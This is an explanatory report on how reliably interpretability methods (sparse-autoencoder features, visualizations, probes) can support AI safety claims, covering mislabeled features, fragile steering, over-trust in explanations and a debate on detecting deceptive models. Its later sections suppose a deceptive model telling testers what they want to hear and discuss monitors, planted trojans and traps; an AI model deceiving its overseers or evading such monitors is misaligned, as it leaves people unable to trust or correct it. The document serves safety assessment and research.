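Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, directly tested the use of a safety-relevant feature from an SAE trained on the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The feature separates people and things the model knows about from those it doesn't, so it might help prevent hallucinations, in which a model makes up an answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898).

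Vicentino compared the SAE feature's score of 0.814 with that of a linear probe, which scored 0.887. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the SAE improved detection. Vicentino then tested whether the feature could be used to make the model better calibrated, meaning more confident when it knows the answer than when it doesn't. Steering with several features induced hallucinations instead. A safety report should include an interval around the score, a comparison with a simpler detector and a causal test. If Vicentino had reported only the 0.814, readers could easily have assumed that amplifying or suppressing the feature would make the model more honest.

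### When the coffee feature activates on coffins

In 2024 Anthropic reported that SAEs had produced interpretable features for its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that researchers could steer the model by amplifying or suppressing these features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce these results on a public model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used existing SAEs, with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and feature labels written by another language model.

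The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and the model with the feature amplified continued it with coffee. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as their labels suggested. But other labels were misleading:

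| Label | What the feature responded to |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", even in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
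| Climate change and its impacts | Almost 97% of all tokens |

The "coff" feature shows that a label can be wrong even if the model does use the feature. When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. So the feature had a consistent effect, but anyone who used it to monitor for coffee would get false alarms on text about funerals. A feature labeled "deception" could similarly respond to a few words that are common in stories about liars.

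Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label. Only two of the five sets activated the matching feature more strongly than the other four, and random matching would average one. Across all layers, more than 150 labels mentioned coffee. If deception is spread over as many features, watching or suppressing one of them may achieve little.

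Steering was fragile too. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger setting produced tennis. With a feature about coffee and health, a setting of 5 produced coffee, 6 produced tea, and 8 began to damage the grammar. The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so some of these results may be ordinary variation. Even without steering, a model that names baseball with one seed might name soccer with another. Repeating each prompt with many seeds would show how much the feature contributed.

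Ronge and colleagues say their examples are not representative, so the study can't show how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for safety-critical uses of the method. This is a good argument against trusting unchecked labels, but it doesn't show that carefully checked features are useless.

They recommend paying less attention to what activates a feature and more to what the feature does to the output. Anthropic's own 2024 results support this. The effect of switching a feature off correlated much better with an estimate of the feature's influence on the output than with the feature's activation. But even a feature that affects the right topic may not affect it in the expected direction. In later work, Anthropic researchers warned that features labeled as related to discrimination would not necessarily make the output more or less discriminatory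 in predictable ways.

### Why an empty search is weak evidence

A single well-tested example is enough to show that a model has a dangerous feature. Showing that it has none requires searching every layer and every kind of input with a method that can find such features. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic's largest SAE in its 2024 work had about 34 million features, which Anthropic thought was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. The SAE also covered only the middle of the model.

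How much an empty search should reassure anyone depends on how often the method misses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous feature, and that the search raises a false alarm for 5% of models without one. The probability that the model has the feature then changes as follows:

| Chance of detecting the feature if it exists | Probability after a finding | Probability after an empty search |
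|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 49% | 52% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 18% | 9.5% |

The best single method in the planted-trigger tests by Casper and colleagues had a 49% success rate. At that rate, a finding raises the probability that the feature is present from 10% to 52%, but an empty search lowers it only to 5.6%. For subtler features, an empty search would barely change the probability. Researchers can also run further tests on a feature they have found, whereas an empty search gives them nothing to test.

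If auditors use visualizations, they should report which kinds of fault the method has detected in tests, and how often. In Denain and Steinhardt's tests, Caricatures detected every network with a planted trojan but none with a class missing from its training data. An auditor who had seen only the trojan results would have trusted the method far too much.

### Do pictures persuade beyond their evidence?

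*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns of the "seductive allure of visualization" and says that relying on individual pictures can lead to cherry-picking, even by accident. The warning sounds plausible, but the best-known evidence that scientific pictures persuade people is weak.

McCabe and Castel (2007), in *Seeing is believing*, asked students to read short articles about brain research. One article argued that television improves mathematical ability because watching it activates the same part of the brain as doing arithmetic. In the first experiment, 156 students rated the scientific reasoning higher when an article came with a brain image than with a bar graph or no picture. In the second, 128 students gave higher ratings with a brain image than with an equally colourful map of brain activity, though this difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided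 test. In the third, 108 students read a real news article, and those who saw a brain image agreed more that brain scans can detect lies. The effect sizes were small to medium (0.26, 0.20 and 0.40).

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, chose the third experiment because it had produced the largest effect, and repeated it ten times with a total of 1,971 people. In the combined original and new data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. So a brain image has little or no effect on whether people accept an article's conclusion.

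Words about the brain had a clearer effect. Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying, and found that it raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. A later analysis of 60 experiments on neuroscience text and images suggests why the results differ. Irrelevant neuroscience raised people's satisfaction and sense of understanding by about 0.28 standard deviations, but their agreement by only about 0.09.

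It is unclear how far this applies to feature visualizations. The brain images repeated information already in the text, whereas a feature visualization is often the main evidence for a claim. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a brain scan may mean no more to most readers than an ink blot. A dog's face is much easier to recognize, so it could have a larger effect on what people believe, but neither study tested this. Colin and colleagues found that people were most confident about the features on which their descriptions agreed least, which fits the idea that pictures affect people's sense of understanding more than their actual understanding.

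### How people use explanations of models

Studies of machine-learning explanations are closer to the case of an assessor. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, along with charts of how each input affected the prediction. The researchers had built six problems into the data and the task. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which caused a spike in the chart. Only four of the 11 noticed a problem. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

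The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs seemed the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Overall, about two thirds leaned towards deployment, even though at most 6% could accurately explain the scores on any of the three kinds of chart. People with more experience of machine learning were more cautious.

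The survey supports the worry about over-trust, with two reservations. Every participant saw charts, so Kaur and colleagues can't tell how willing people would have been to deploy the model without them. The charts also described a table of census data, and people may react differently to pictures.

In a randomized trial, 457 clinicians used descriptions and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image-based explanations of those predictions reduced the drop to 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations openly showed the AI relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density.

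*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a saliency map. The difference from adding the map was not statistically significant.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and argues that explanations can themselves increase over-reliance. It cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. The trial with clinicians doesn't support this stronger claim, since the explanations didn't make their diagnoses worse. But it does show that people can see the evidence of a fault and still follow the faulty prediction, so an assessor can't assume that a misleading visualization will look wrong to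 an attentive viewer. A simple precaution, which *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* also favours, is to make viewers write down why the AI might be wrong before they decide.

### Can interpretability reliably find deception?

Behavioural tests have a real weakness, which is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could say whatever its testers want to hear. Faking its internal processing seems much harder, and this is often why people want to use interpretability for safety. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda used to think, for this reason, that looking inside models was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, but he has changed his mind.

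Nanda objects to the argument because it is a double standard to criticise behavioural tests for their flaws while overlooking equally serious flaws in interpretability. For example, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and even the best tools for separating them make errors. These problems would remain even if no model ever tried to hide its thoughts.

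Nanda suggests defining high reliability roughly as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Demonstrating something close to this would be very difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 99.9% of deceptive cases, a researcher would have to run it on about 3,000 independent, known cases of deception without a miss. The cases would also have to resemble deception by future models, which nobody can check in advance.

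Nanda still expects interpretability to help as one safeguard among several, because its errors may differ from those of other methods. If behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive cases and an internal monitor catches half of the missed ones, the combined miss rate falls to 5%. That is a large improvement, but still 50 times the 0.1% that Nanda's standard would allow. He also recommends having a second model read the first one's written reasoning, editing that reasoning so the first model believes nobody is testing it, and setting traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions. He is not very confident in his forecast about interpretability, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might one day find better methods or inspect every SAE feature in detail.

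*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It lists methods, including feature visualization, that seemed promising at first and then ran into trouble. In one case, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. In another, Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and later made research on them a lower priority.

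Their more general argument is that a large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave out most of the details, including the rare cases in which safety failures often occur. This is a strong argument against expecting a complete explanation of a model. It is a weaker argument against a monitor for one particular behaviour, because the monitor can be useful without explaining the rest of the model.

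Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes to have an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that MRI can show which areas of the brain are involved in a task but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. They prefer to study patterns across many neurons, and say they have used such patterns to make models more honest. These patterns are often directions in activation space, so a claim based on one needs the same evidence as a claim about any other unit.

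The two sides disagree mainly about how much future research will achieve. For decisions about current models, Nanda's position seems the most useful. An internal feature can be a good reason to investigate a model further, or one of several reasons for confidence in it, but it can't replace testing the model's behavior.

### What to ask for beside the image

A model's maker can deliberately cause visualizations to mislead, so an assessor needs enough access to reproduce the important results independently. Whoever presents an image in support of a safety claim should also be able to supply:

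- the exact claim, with a result that would have counted against it
- the number of units, settings and pictures the team looked at, and a random sample of those it left out
- pictures of the same unit made with a different prior, and pictures from a scrambled network
- inputs from the whole activation range, including cases where the label predicts a response and the unit gives none
- the effect of switching the unit off and of amplifying it, over many prompts and random seeds, compared with the same changes to random units
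- the score of a simple probe on the same task, and the results of behavioural tests
- the share of planted features of a similar kind that the same search found, and the layers and inputs it did not cover

The last item matters most when the team claims that a dangerous feature is absent. If the team can't say how often its search misses such features, finding none shouldn't count in favour of releasing the model.
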